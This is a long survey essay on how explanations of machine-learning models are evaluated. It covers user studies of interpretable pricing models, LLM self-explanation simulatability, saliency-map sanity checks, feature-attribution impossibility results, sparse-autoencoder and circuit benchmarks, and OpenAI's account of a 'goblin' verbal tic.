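Participants predicted the visible two-feature model better than the hidden eight-feature one, but they did not follow it more closely on ordinary apartments. Their estimates differed from the model's by about the same amount in both cases, although they reported slightly more confidence in the visible model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Every group with a model priced ordinary apartments better than the group without one, but would have done better still by copying the model's answer.

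People who could see the model's coefficients corrected it less on the unusual three-bathroom apartment than people who could not. The researchers had invented that apartment, so it had no true price. The other unusual apartment, which had two bathrooms, was real. The group without a model priced it most accurately, and participants who could see the coefficients made larger errors than those who used the model with its coefficients hidden.

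| Experiment | People | Predicting the model | Following it on ordinary apartments | Correcting it on three-bathroom apartments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. New York prices | 1,250 | Best with two visible coefficients | No significant difference | Worse with visible coefficients |
| 2. Prices cut to a tenth | 750 | Best with two visible coefficients | No significant difference | Worse with visible coefficients |
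| 3. Own estimate first | 1,000 | Not tested | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| 4. Warning about odd layouts | 800 | Not tested | Not tested | Worse with visible coefficients, unless people saw the warning |

The second experiment dealt with the objection that New York prices had simply baffled people from elsewhere. In the third, participants priced all twelve apartments before they knew that there would be a model, and revised their estimates after seeing its predictions. This let the researchers calculate the weight of advice, a standard measure of how far advice moves someone:

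weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1,000,000 and settles on $900,000 has moved halfway toward the prediction, which is a weight of 0.5. People did not move significantly further toward the predictions of the visible two-feature model than toward those of the hidden eight-feature one. It also did not matter whether the hidden model's predictions were labeled "Model" or "Human Expert".

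Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected two reasons why visible coefficients had made people worse at correcting the model's mistakes. One was anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has already seen. In the first two experiments, people who understood the model had just written down its inflated price as their guess of what it would predict. People who couldn't see the coefficients guessed lower, apparently because they assumed the model would allow for the apartment's strange layout. Predicting the model accurately therefore gave people a worse starting point for their own estimates. The other reason was information overload, since a display full of coefficients might draw attention away from the apartment itself.

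The fourth experiment removed the guessing step, and people who could see the model's coefficients still corrected it less, so anchoring on their own guesses can't be the whole reason. Some participants also saw a red message saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. These participants corrected the model more, and seeing the coefficients no longer put them at a disadvantage. This result fits the overload account, although the researchers never measured attention directly.

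### Which explanations are easiest to use?

If too much information is the problem, designers need to know what kind of information is hardest for readers to process. Doshi-Velez and Kim had guessed that the difficulty would depend on the number and form of an explanation's cognitive chunks, and both worked on the experiments that tested this. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) wrote sets of rules by hand and asked people to apply them to aliens. In one version, the rules recommended meals, for instance dairy or vegetables when the weather was rainy and the alien was grumpy. In the other, they recommended drugs for symptoms. The experiments used aliens so that participants wouldn't rely on what they already knew about food or medicine.

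The researchers varied the number and length of the rules, how often the same condition appeared in different rules, and how many new concepts the rules introduced. A new concept was a combination of conditions that recurred across the rules and was either given a name or spelled out each time. Participants either worked out a recommendation from the rules, checked whether a given recommendation agreed with the rules, or decided whether a changed observation would change whether it agreed.

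New concepts affected performance more than repeated conditions did across all three tasks and both settings. An earlier version, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), reports that almost every kind of added complexity lengthened response times, but that extra lines and new concepts had much bigger effects than repetition. A designer who wants people to read a rule set quickly should therefore worry more about defining a new category, such as "unstable patient", than about mentioning blood pressure in five rules. This advice concerns only reading speed, because the tasks counted a recommendation as correct if it followed from the rules, so people had no way to discover that a rule was bad.

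Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested five explanation methods, including LIME, on text and tabular data. People predicted a model's outputs before and after seeing explanations, so the researchers could measure the gain. They found clear improvements in very few cases. LIME helped with tabular data, and a method based on typical examples helped people predict how a changed input would change the output. People's ratings of the explanations didn't show which ones had helped them.

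### Accepting advice, right or wrong

An explanation that helps people predict a model may still not improve their decisions. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021), participants judged whether reviews of beer and books were positive, or answered questions from a law school admission test, with advice from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The advice improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether or not it was correct.

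Simple arithmetic explains why those two findings occur together. If a person and an AI are equally accurate, each is right equally often in the cases where only one of them is right. An explanation that persuades people to switch to the AI's answer, whether or not that answer is right, will therefore fix as many errors as it causes. People become more dependent on the AI, but their average accuracy stays the same. To raise accuracy, the explanation would have to be more persuasive when the AI is right than when it is wrong.

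Some evidence suggests that people do not examine incorrect explanations more closely than correct ones. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), a study of clinical decision support, participants spent longer on more complex types of explanation, but an explanation's correctness had no significant effect on the time they spent. Time is a crude measure of scrutiny, since a doctor may spot an absurd explanation at a glance. Still, the result is consistent with the suspicion of Buçinca and colleagues that people making a decision may skip the explanation and accept the advice.

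Predicting a model and catching its mistakes also require different knowledge. To predict the price of the three-bathroom apartment, a participant had to know how the number of bathrooms affects the model's price. Seeing that the price was wrong required an independent idea of what such an apartment is worth, and the participant had to think of using it. The coefficients provide only the first kind of knowledge. People can use them to spot a mistake only by comparing them with what they know about apartments, which they may not do while busy working out the model's answer.

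### Predicting a language model from its own explanations

Readers can test a large language model's explanation of its own answer by using it to predict how the model will answer related questions. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) proposed such a test in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* and called the property it measures counterfactual simulatability. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*. Asked whether dolphins swim, a model answers yes and explains that all aquatic animals swim. A reader would infer that it will also answer yes for starfish. If it answers no, the explanation has misled the reader about the model, even though the answer about dolphins was correct.

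Chen and colleagues reversed the counterfactual task of Doshi-Velez and Kim by telling people how an input had changed and asking them to predict the model's output. They found that explanations from OpenAI's models of the time often led to wrong predictions, and that explanations people found plausible were no more reliable than others.

How well an explanation helps people predict a model's answers depends heavily on the follow-up question. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, discuss an example from Chen and colleagues in which a model compares the weights of a hummingbird and a pea, and the follow-up asks whether a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill. The reader can't predict the answer without knowing what weight the model assigns to a dollar bill, which there was no reason to mention in the explanation. Free-text answers are also hard to predict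 exactly. A reader told that a news summary should include the key event can infer that a summary about the Paris Olympics will mention the opening ceremony, but not how the sentence will be worded.

Mayne and colleagues avoided both problems by using yes-or-no questions about real records, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will soon leave. The follow-up was another record from the same dataset that differed in at most two features. They collected 7,000 such pairs, and explanations from 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Five language models, some of which were also among the 18, played the reader and predicted each answer with and without the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations deliver:

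normalised simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the readers get 70% right without explanations and 80% with them, they have gained 10 of the missing 30 points, for a score of 33%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%, a gain of 4 to 11 percentage points in accuracy. Scores varied by subject, from 43% on diabetes to 6% on moral dilemmas about which group of pedestrians a car should hit. The models sometimes change their answers at random, which makes a perfect score impossible, but this accounts for less than half of the shortfall in the two models the researchers checked.

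For between 5% and 15% of the explanations, all five readers made the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and cited the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the two groups, it chose to swerve into the men.

Most of the benefit would be available from any competent model that reasoned about the same case. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one that a model from another family had written for the same answer, and readers kept roughly nine-tenths of the benefit. For GPT-5 models, for example, the models' own explanations scored 35.9%, and explanations by models from other families scored 31.7%. The researchers treat the remaining gap, which was between 2 and 4 points in every family, as evidence that models know something about themselves, and it may be.

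Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, found a similar result using a different task. They asked three small open models questions about Wikipedia passages, and a language model predicted the answers to 1,204 follow-up questions on the same passages. The type of explanation made a large difference.

| What the predicting model saw | Extra answers predicted exactly, in percentage points |
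|---|---|
| The step-by-step reasoning that preceded the answer | 18 to 24 |
| The sentence with the highest attribution score | 10 to 17 |
| That sentence with its highest-scoring words | 8 to 9 |
| A justification written after the answer | 3 to 4 |
| The highest-scoring evidence, rewritten as fluent prose | 2 |
| The highest-scoring single words | −1 to 1 |

The fluent version contained the same evidence as the plain templates and helped much less than the quoted sentence. Step-by-step reasoning helped most, but again much of the information in it was not specific to the model. The Llama model's reasoning improved predictions of Llama's answers by 24 points and predictions of the other two models' answers by 18 points on average.

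Information that fits any competent model should be least useful when a model does something peculiar, which is often when people want an explanation. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied such cases. They ran several models on tens of thousands of prompts, most of them from real users, and had an AI agent pick out unexpected behaviour and look for its cause by editing the prompts. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B described a short piece of code and, in 26 of 30 attempts, gave the wrong range for the random numbers it produces. The code called its two parameters "max" and "min", which was misleading because the second was added to the result. When the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in one of 30 attempts.

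An explanation of that mistake should help a reader predict the effect of the new names. Karvonen and colleagues gave five language models a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would substantially change the agent's behaviour. None of the five predicted better when also given the agent's own explanation of what it had done. The researchers then trained models to write explanations like the agent's. These helped weak readers but made strong readers less accurate, because the explanations confidently named specific causes that were often wrong. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that their results may differ from those of Mayne and colleagues because the tasks were different. Explaining a yes-or-no verdict on a short list of features is a more structured task than explaining an odd mistake in a long conversation.

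Tools for reading the model's activations did not help either. Claude Opus 4.8 judged 1,294 proposed edits for Gemma and reached an AUC of 0.814 from the conversation alone. With a sparse autoencoder, or with either of two tools that put activations into words, it reached between 0.808 and 0.812. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the thing that the edit changed and the behaviour in question, but seldom connected them. The researchers searched one tool's outputs for an explicit statement that one caused the other and found it for 3 of the 479 edits that mattered. In one case, Gemma had filled in the name of a streamer, "xqc", that no one had asked about, copying it from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. The tool described the activations in terms of famous streamers, so Opus, which had answered correctly without the tool, concluded that the default setting was irrelevant.

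### When the reader is a person

In all of these results, the reader is a language model. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, also tested 28 people, using Hase and Bansal's before-and-after design and GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no general knowledge questions. With explanations, the participants' accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, and their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. With so few people, the two-point gain in accuracy could easily be chance. The increase in confidence is much less likely to be chance, and the small gain in accuracy does not justify it.

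On a similar test, strong language models gained about 15 points and weak ones about 30. On the questions that people also answered, the model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, compared with about 50% for random guessing. Researchers therefore can't assume that an explanation that helps a language model will also help a person.

Participants predicted well when the explanation stated a criterion that applied directly to the follow-up question. But their written reasons show that some abandoned a correct prediction because of a persuasive detail. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs and concluded that the model would call police work dangerous.

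### Were the tests unfair to the explanations?

Defenders of explanation methods can reply that these experiments tested the wrong people on the wrong tasks with poor displays. Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024), in *Why do explanations fail?*, make this reply more precise. An explanation succeeds only if the model predicts accurately, the explanation is faithful and meets the user's needs, and the user understands it and uses it properly. Researchers can't tell from a disappointing user study alone which of these conditions wasn't met. Bove and colleagues recommend checking faithfulness first, since developers can do so without involving users.

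The reply is a reasonable objection to several of the experiments. Online workers have little reason to study a pricing model, and researchers who use rules about aliens deliberately exclude the expertise that a doctor would use to spot a bad recommendation. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues acknowledge that they tested one kind of model in one domain, and that some of its details may have put people off. The eight-feature version subtracted money for additional rooms, which makes sense only to someone who knows how regression handles correlated features. The size of an effect can also depend on the questions. In the study of 28 people, explanations changed accuracy by −2 to +6 points, depending on how the researchers constructed the follow-up.

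Some defenders have built displays for experts instead. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues show rules and several feature attributions side by side, so that a specialist can see where the methods disagree and compare them with what is known in the field. Their three evaluators thought this helped them avoid trusting predictions too much, though the one without a background in explanation methods found it harder to relate the rules to the attributions. These are opinions, which Hase and Bansal's evidence suggests are a poor guide to whether an explanation helps. Amarasinghe and colleagues found that even professional fraud analysts, tested under realistic conditions, did no better with explanations than with the model's score alone.

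The apartment experiments are the hardest evidence for defenders of explanations to dismiss. Nobody can blame the results on an unfaithful explanation, because the visible coefficients were the model itself. The remaining possible causes are the users and the display, and the fourth experiment showed that a better display can help. But the improvement came from warning people that a case was unusual, and someone has to know that before they can add the warning. Among people who saw the warning, those with visible coefficients corrected the model no better than those without.

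The coefficients did help Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues find the fault. They designed the odd apartments by reading the model and noticing that it would overvalue extra bathrooms, which they say would have been harder with a black box. They were looking for inputs that would make the model fail, whereas their participants were trying to price apartments.

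## How can an explanation be tested when the true one is unknown?

The visible coefficients in the apartment experiments didn't need to be checked against the model, but most explanations come from a separate method and could be wrong. Researchers test such an explanation by working out what else should happen if it is right, then checking whether that happens. They can't compare it with the true reason for the model's output, because if they knew that reason, they wouldn't need the method.

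### Faithful or merely convincing?

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that such checks should separate an explanation's faithfulness to the model from its plausibility to people, since it can have either without the other. For example, developers can train a second network on explanations written by people and have it write similar ones for the first model's decisions. These will sound reasonable, but nothing in this training makes them reflect what the first model computed. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who reads an explanation alongside a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, and assumes the explanation gives the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind to give that judge.

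They conclude that nobody should measure faithfulness by asking people to rate explanations. Raters would need to understand the model already to tell whether an explanation was faithful, so their ratings measure plausibility instead. They also warn against scoring explanations by answers that people have marked as correct. When a model makes a mistake, a faithful explanation has to give the model's bad reason, which a person would not have chosen.

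They also reject users' performance as evidence of faithfulness. Suppose a heatmap highlights random meaningful words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users will trust the model when the heatmap looks sensible and so make better decisions, although every heatmap is false. By this argument, success in Doshi-Velez and Kim's application-grounded evaluation shows that an explanation is useful, but not that it is true. Conversely, in the apartment experiments, perfectly faithful coefficients made people worse at correcting the model.

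Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as all-or-nothing. An explanation simplifies the model, so it is bound to go wrong on some inputs, as Rudin also argued, yet researchers had repeatedly declared a method unfaithful after finding a counterexample. Rudin rejected post hoc explanations for high-stakes decisions, whereas Jacovi and Goldberg want to know how faithful a method is, and on which tasks and inputs. A method might be faithful enough for judging film reviews but not for answering questions, or faithful enough for one group of similar inputs. They hold inherently interpretable models to the same standard. Some researchers had assumed that attention weights, which set how much a language model draws on each word, explained its decisions, but later experiments cast doubt on this. Jacovi and Goldberg call for a graded measure of faithfulness but do not supply one.

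### Deleting the important inputs

One common test of a feature attribution is to delete the inputs with the highest scores. For a photograph, the researcher ranks the pixels by score, replaces the top few per cent with a neutral colour, and runs the classifier again. If the scores are right, the classifier's accuracy should fall faster than it would if other pixels were deleted. The test takes little computation and requires no human judgment.

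Testing an explanation by deleting inputs, which here means setting them to 0, can go wrong when the inputs interact. Suppose one model computes x₁ OR x₂, another computes x₁ AND x₂, and both inputs are 1.

| Inputs left at 1 | x₁ OR x₂ | x₁ AND x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| Only x₁ | 1 | 0 |
| Only x₂ | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

Deleting either input alone leaves the output of the OR model at 1. A researcher who deletes one input at a time will therefore call both irrelevant, although they alone determine the output. Deleting them together reveals the mistake, but n inputs form 2ⁿ possible groups, which is far too many to test when the inputs are the pixels of a photograph.

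Deletion also produces images unlike any that the classifier has seen. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured the effect of this on a classifier that labelled 76.7% of ordinary test photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. They then trained new classifiers on photographs that had lost pixels in the same way, and these reached 63.5%. Most of the useful information was still in the pictures, and the original classifier had failed mainly because they differed from the images it was trained on. A steep fall in accuracy after deletion is therefore weak evidence that the deleted pixels were important.

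### Retraining after deletion

Hooker and colleagues proposed a test that includes retraining, called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). They used an attribution method to score the pixels in every training and test image, replaced the top-scoring pixels with the average colour, and trained new classifiers from scratch on the altered images. The more accuracy these classifiers lost, the better they rated the method. They repeated this for 18 variants of attribution methods on three collections of photographs, replacing between 10% and 90% of the pixels.

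Three popular methods did no better than choosing pixels at random, and usually did worse. The simplest was the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if each pixel changed very slightly. The others were Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients on the way from a blank image to the real one, and Guided Backpropagation. Two other methods did far better than random. Both compute an attribution for many noisy copies of the image, then combine the scores, one by averaging their squares and the other by taking their variance.

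A drawback of retraining is that it tests a new classifier, not the one whose behaviour the scores were meant to explain. It also doesn't solve the problem of redundancy. If two inputs carry the same information and the researcher deletes one, the new classifier learns to use the other and loses no accuracy. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this and delete pixels in several stages, so that a sudden drop in accuracy will show when the last copy of some information has gone.

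Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found a more awkward flaw. ROAR rewards deletions that come in solid blocks, even when they don't depend on the original classifier. On photographs of birds, deleting a random half of the pixels left the retrained classifier with 71% accuracy, but deleting one random rectangle of the same area left it with 28%. Blurring existing saliency maps, which can't add information about the classifier, also improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons. A later variant of the test, ROAD, had the same weakness. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that their two best methods seemed to remove whole objects, so part of those methods' advantage may come from the shape of their maps.

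### Randomising the model

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tests whether saliency maps change when what a network has learned is destroyed, as they should if they reflect that learning. One test replaces the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compares the new maps with the original. Another trains a network on shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of them. This network has learned nothing about how images relate to their true labels, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

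Gradient maps changed substantially in both tests, as did Grad-CAM maps, which use gradients at the network's last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation produced almost the same map no matter how many layers the researchers randomised. Its maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without any training. An outline of a bird looks like evidence that the network has found the bird, so these maps are plausible but not faithful. Yet Guided Backpropagation came first on most of the formal metrics in the comparison by Kares and colleagues.

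Inspecting the maps by eye was not enough to spot the problem. With Integrated Gradients, the bird was still visible after several layers were randomised. But the signs of the scores, which show whether a pixel counts for or against the label, lost all relation to the original signs almost as soon as the randomising began.

A method can pass this test and still be wrong, because passing shows only that the map depends on the weights. Plain gradients passed but did no better than random pixels in ROAR. Failing does not prove a method wrong either, because the result also depends on the task and the data, according to *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021). Its experiments used images of two objects, such as a digit and a shape, where only one determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object, and its maps looked clearly different from those of a random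 network. In a photograph of a single bird, by contrast, a good explanation and a mere outline may cover much the same pixels, which leaves little difference for the test to detect.

### Planting a known cause

Researchers can test an explanation method on cases where they already know the true explanation, as with the two-object images. They make a dataset in which a known cue determines the label, or build a network that computes its output in a known way, and then check whether the method finds that cue or computation. Baer and colleagues did this with a simulated AI that classified curves by their peaks and valleys. If the researchers rely on a cue in the data, they also have to confirm that the trained network uses it, since the network may have learned to predict the same labels from something else. Some studies plant a fault and test whether people notice it with the help of an explanation,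 but their results depend on the people as well as the method.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested sparse autoencoders on artificial activations built from known features. The features were 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions, and each activation was made by adding up about 20 of them. They trained four designs of autoencoder, and set each one up with the number of features and how many to expect at once. When some features were much more common than others, as in real language models, all four designs reproduced the activations fairly well, accounting for 71% of the variance. But three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were common ones. The 71% figure alone would not have shown that most of the features were missing.

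A planted test has a known correct answer, but only for an artificial case. The features in Korznikov and colleagues' test occurred independently of each other, unlike those in a real network, and the researchers expect realistic correlations to make recovery even harder. A network trained on real data may also rely on many weak cues at once, and researchers can plant only causes they have thought of.

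### What can attribution scores reveal in principle?

Attribution methods that come with mathematical guarantees still need testing. SHAP, one of the most widely used, handles the OR example better than single deletion does. It starts with both inputs at 0, switches them to 1 one at a time in every possible order, and averages how much switching each input changes the output. For x₁ OR x₂, the first switch raises the output to 1 and the second adds nothing, so each input scores ½. The scores add up to the whole change, and neither input looks irrelevant. But for x₁ AND x₂, the first switch does nothing and the second raises the output to 1, so each input again scores ½. The scores alone therefore don't show whether deleting x₁ would change the output, which it would in the AND model but not in the OR model.

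Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a much more general result of this kind. It applies to every method that is both complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if the scores φⱼ for an input x always add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on a baseline, a set of comparison inputs X:

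Σ φⱼ = f(x) − E[f(X)]

Some models are a sum of functions that each take a single feature. A method is linear if, for every such model, it gives each feature the same score it would give if that feature's function were the whole model.

The user in the theorem wants to know how the output responds when one feature moves a little way from its present value. A loan applicant, for instance, may ask whether a higher income would help or hurt. The user has two hypotheses and must choose between them from the scores alone. Specificity is the probability of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true, each for the least favourable model. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that

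specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A user who ignores the scores and tosses a coin achieves 0.5 for both, which is already as good as the theorem allows.

The proof assumes that the baseline includes some values of the feature outside the small range the user asks about, and that the class of possible models is rich enough to vary freely outside that range. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy the second assumption. One can then keep a model's behavior near x fixed and change it elsewhere until the feature's score takes any chosen value. Income can therefore get the same score for an applicant in a model where it helps and in one where it hurts.

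This is a worst-case result, and explanation methods might do better on real models. Bilodeau and colleagues tested them on eight standard datasets, changing one feature by up to a tenth of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables of data, but on images every method was close to guessing. The image result counts less against the methods because each feature was a single pixel, and few people use a saliency map to learn what one pixel does.

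There are several ways around the theorem. If the model is linear, all these methods give the right answer. The gradient works by definition for very small changes. Extra knowledge about the data or the training might also rule out the models that cause the problem. The user can also skip the scores and run the model on many nearby inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would show whether a model responds to any of ten watermark pixels, with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90%, provided that its output can't change too steeply. Their advice, similar to Krishnan's, is to decide exactly what you want to know and then measure it directly.

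Correlated inputs make even simple models hard to explain. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single features fail on extremely simple functions when the features are correlated, and proposes scoring groups of features instead. In the OR example, the pair would get the credit. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof about feature rankings. When two inputs carry nearly the same information, equally accurate models may rely on either one. A ranking that is faithful to each model must then differ between models, so it can't be stable under retraining unless it avoids ranking either input above the other.

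### Can a language model grade descriptions of features?

Sparse autoencoders create a testing problem because they produce tens of thousands of features or more, and each needs a description. Researchers usually have one language model write the descriptions and another grade them. In a typical procedure, used by Korznikov and colleagues, a model reads up to 15 passages that strongly activate a feature and writes a short description, such as "sentiment terms". A second model then sees the description and 100 other passages, half of which activate the feature, and predicts which ones do. The score is the share of correct predictions, and guessing gives 0.5. This is the forward simulation Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed, but with a language model in place of the human reader and a single feature in place of the whole model.

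The score measures whether the description fits the feature, but doesn't show that the feature is a genuine part of the model's computation. Korznikov and colleagues tested this limitation by deliberately restricting the training of autoencoders. Training normally adjusts the direction in activation space that each feature stands for. In one version, the researchers fixed these directions at random values, and in another they let them move only a short way from a random start. The second version's descriptions scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 for a normal autoencoder. This version also did as well as the normal one when the researchers used features to edit one fact in the model, such as the country that Paris is in, without disturbing others.

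That comparison is less damning than it looks, because the limit on movement left training a good deal of room. Each feature had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. A feature within this limit can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a direction at right angles to its start. When the directions were completely fixed, the autoencoder did worse on most measures. It accounted for 58% of the variance in the activations instead of 85%, and scored about 0.6 instead of 0.73 for editing facts. Training therefore does achieve something, but a good description score is poor evidence of how much. Simple alternatives are another useful baseline. Orgad and colleagues cite a benchmark on which prompting and fine-tuning often steered language models better than interpretability methods did.

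The same description can also score well on one measure and poorly on another. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee et al., 2026) uses three scores. The detection score measures whether a language model can use the description to pick out the passages that activate a feature. The fuzz score measures whether the model can tell if the words marked in a passage are the ones that activate the feature or random ones. The embedding score compares the meaning of the description and the passages numerically, without a language model as judge. Suppose a feature responds to the word "integral" and its description reads "mathematics". The detection score may be high, because the passages are about mathematics, while the fuzz score is low, because the description doesn't single out the word. The general finding that such scores conflict comes from earlier work. *DECODE* adds a comparison between a rule based on the scores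 and human judgment.

Three specialists each labelled a sample of one autoencoder's 16,384 features after reading passages that activated them, and a classifier extended the labels to the rest. Some features were noisy, meaning that the passages had nothing in common and no description could be right. A rule based on the automatic scores classified 58% of the noisy features as well explained and only 10% as noisy. The specialists identified between 67% and 87% of the noisy features, but they were worse than the rule at recognising features that were well explained. These percentages measure agreement with the labels that one of the researchers, with help from a language model, gave to 233 features.

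The specialists' work doesn't break Jacovi and Goldberg's rule against human ratings, at least in spirit, because they judged whether a description matched the passages in front of them, not whether it sounded convincing. One specialist found a feature that responded to words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not to "state", which had its own feature. Both features had accurate descriptions, so only comparing them, not scoring either one alone, could show that the autoencoder had split the pattern arbitrarily.

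### A benchmark for circuits and variables

Researchers who look for circuits have usually tested them by ablation, but in different ways. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) uses the same tasks and measures to compare methods for finding circuits. One task is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", where the answer is "Mary". The others are arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question.

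To score a circuit C, the researchers ablate everything outside it and measure m, how strongly the model still prefers the right answer to a specified wrong one. They compare the result with the full network N and with a network in which they have ablated everything, written ∅:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

A circuit that behaves like the full network scores 1. Larger circuits reach 1 more easily, so the benchmark measures how far the scores of a method's circuits are from 1, averaged over circuit sizes from 0.1% to 100% of the network's connections. A perfect method would have an average distance of 0.

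The result of an ablation test depends heavily on what replaces the ablated activations. The replacement can be the component's activation on a counterfactual prompt, such as the same sentence with different names. It can also be the component's average activation, or a constant chosen to do as little damage as possible. Mueller and colleagues credit Miller and colleagues (2024) with pointing out that the choice of counterfactual largely defines the task. If the counterfactual replaces a name in the sentence with a random one, the circuit has to account for why the model prefers "Mary" to that name, which is a narrower question than how the model produces "Mary" at all.

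The benchmark's results show how large the effect can be. The first three rows of the table use the same fast method to estimate what each connection contributes, but each row uses a different replacement. The last column gives the probability that a connection inside a known circuit ranks above one outside it, in a network trained to contain that circuit.

| How the circuit was found | Distance from the full model, GPT-2, names task (0 is best) | Recovery of the planted circuit (1 is best) |
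|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual activations | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| Average activations | 0.29 | 0.78 |
| Least damaging constant | 0.30 | 0.77 |
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.44 |

Counterfactual activations look ten times better in the middle column, but the benchmark also grades the circuits with counterfactual activations, which Mueller and colleagues expected to favour them. On the planted circuit, where the answer is known, they did slightly worse. Anyone comparing two published circuits therefore needs to know which ablation each team used, both to find the circuit and to score it.

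Ablating each connection, which is slower than estimating the effect, did best on GPT-2, with a distance of 0.02. On the planted circuit it scored 0.28, worse than random. Mueller and colleagues suggest that it had too few examples, and that ablating connections one at a time may not predict the effect of ablating many at once. The second explanation is the OR problem again, this time among connections inside the network.

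The benchmark's other track tests claims that a particular part of a network stores a particular quantity. A person adding 17 and 25 carries a one, and the network may do something similar. To check, researchers replace the activations that supposedly hold the carried digit with those from 30 + 47, where there is nothing to carry. If the claim is right, the network should now answer 32 instead of 42. The best method for Llama-3.1, which uses knowledge of the intended quantity to learn where to look for it, produced the predicted answer in 65% of cases at the best layer. The figure was 55% for features from a sparse autoencoder and 58% for the network's raw activations. Across the benchmark, the autoencoder features were no better than raw activations.

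Methods have improved since. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a competition that used the same benchmark. Researchers found better circuits by combining several methods and by filtering out components whose effects were unstable. Non-linear methods were substantially better at locating quantities.

For the carried digit and similar quantities, Mueller and colleagues first discard every prompt that the model answers incorrectly. A high score on this track is therefore evidence only about how the model gets sums right. Jacovi and Goldberg had insisted that an explanation should work for wrong predictions as well as right ones. To test that, researchers would have to check whether the explanation also predicts the model's mistakes.

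## What does detecting an error take, and what does explaining it add?

Before researchers can check whether an explanation predicts a model's mistakes, they have to find some mistakes. People who deal with a faulty model may be doing any of four tasks:

- Flagging an output as wrong.
- Describing the kind of input on which errors cluster.
- Identifying the cause, which may lie in the input, the model's computation or the training data.
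- Repairing the fault, and predicting what else the repair will change.

Flagging an error counts as detection because it doesn't require explaining why the error occurred. Describing a cluster of errors goes further because it lets us predict where errors will occur, but it may not show what would prevent them.

### The goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a fault for which the company carried out all four tasks. Beginning with GPT-5.1 in late 2025, its models used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in more and more of their metaphors. A single goblin in an answer was harmless, so the fault could be seen only in how often the creatures appeared. After users complained that the model spoke to them in an oddly familiar way, staff began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few goblins asked them to include the word "goblin"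 in the check. Its use in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch of GPT-5.1. The increase showed that something had changed, but the level of use didn't look alarming.

After GPT-5.4, a second analysis found that goblin mentions were concentrated in responses from ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, which users could select and which gave the model standing instructions to be playful. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, so its responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often, on average, as other responses. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, and mentions fell.

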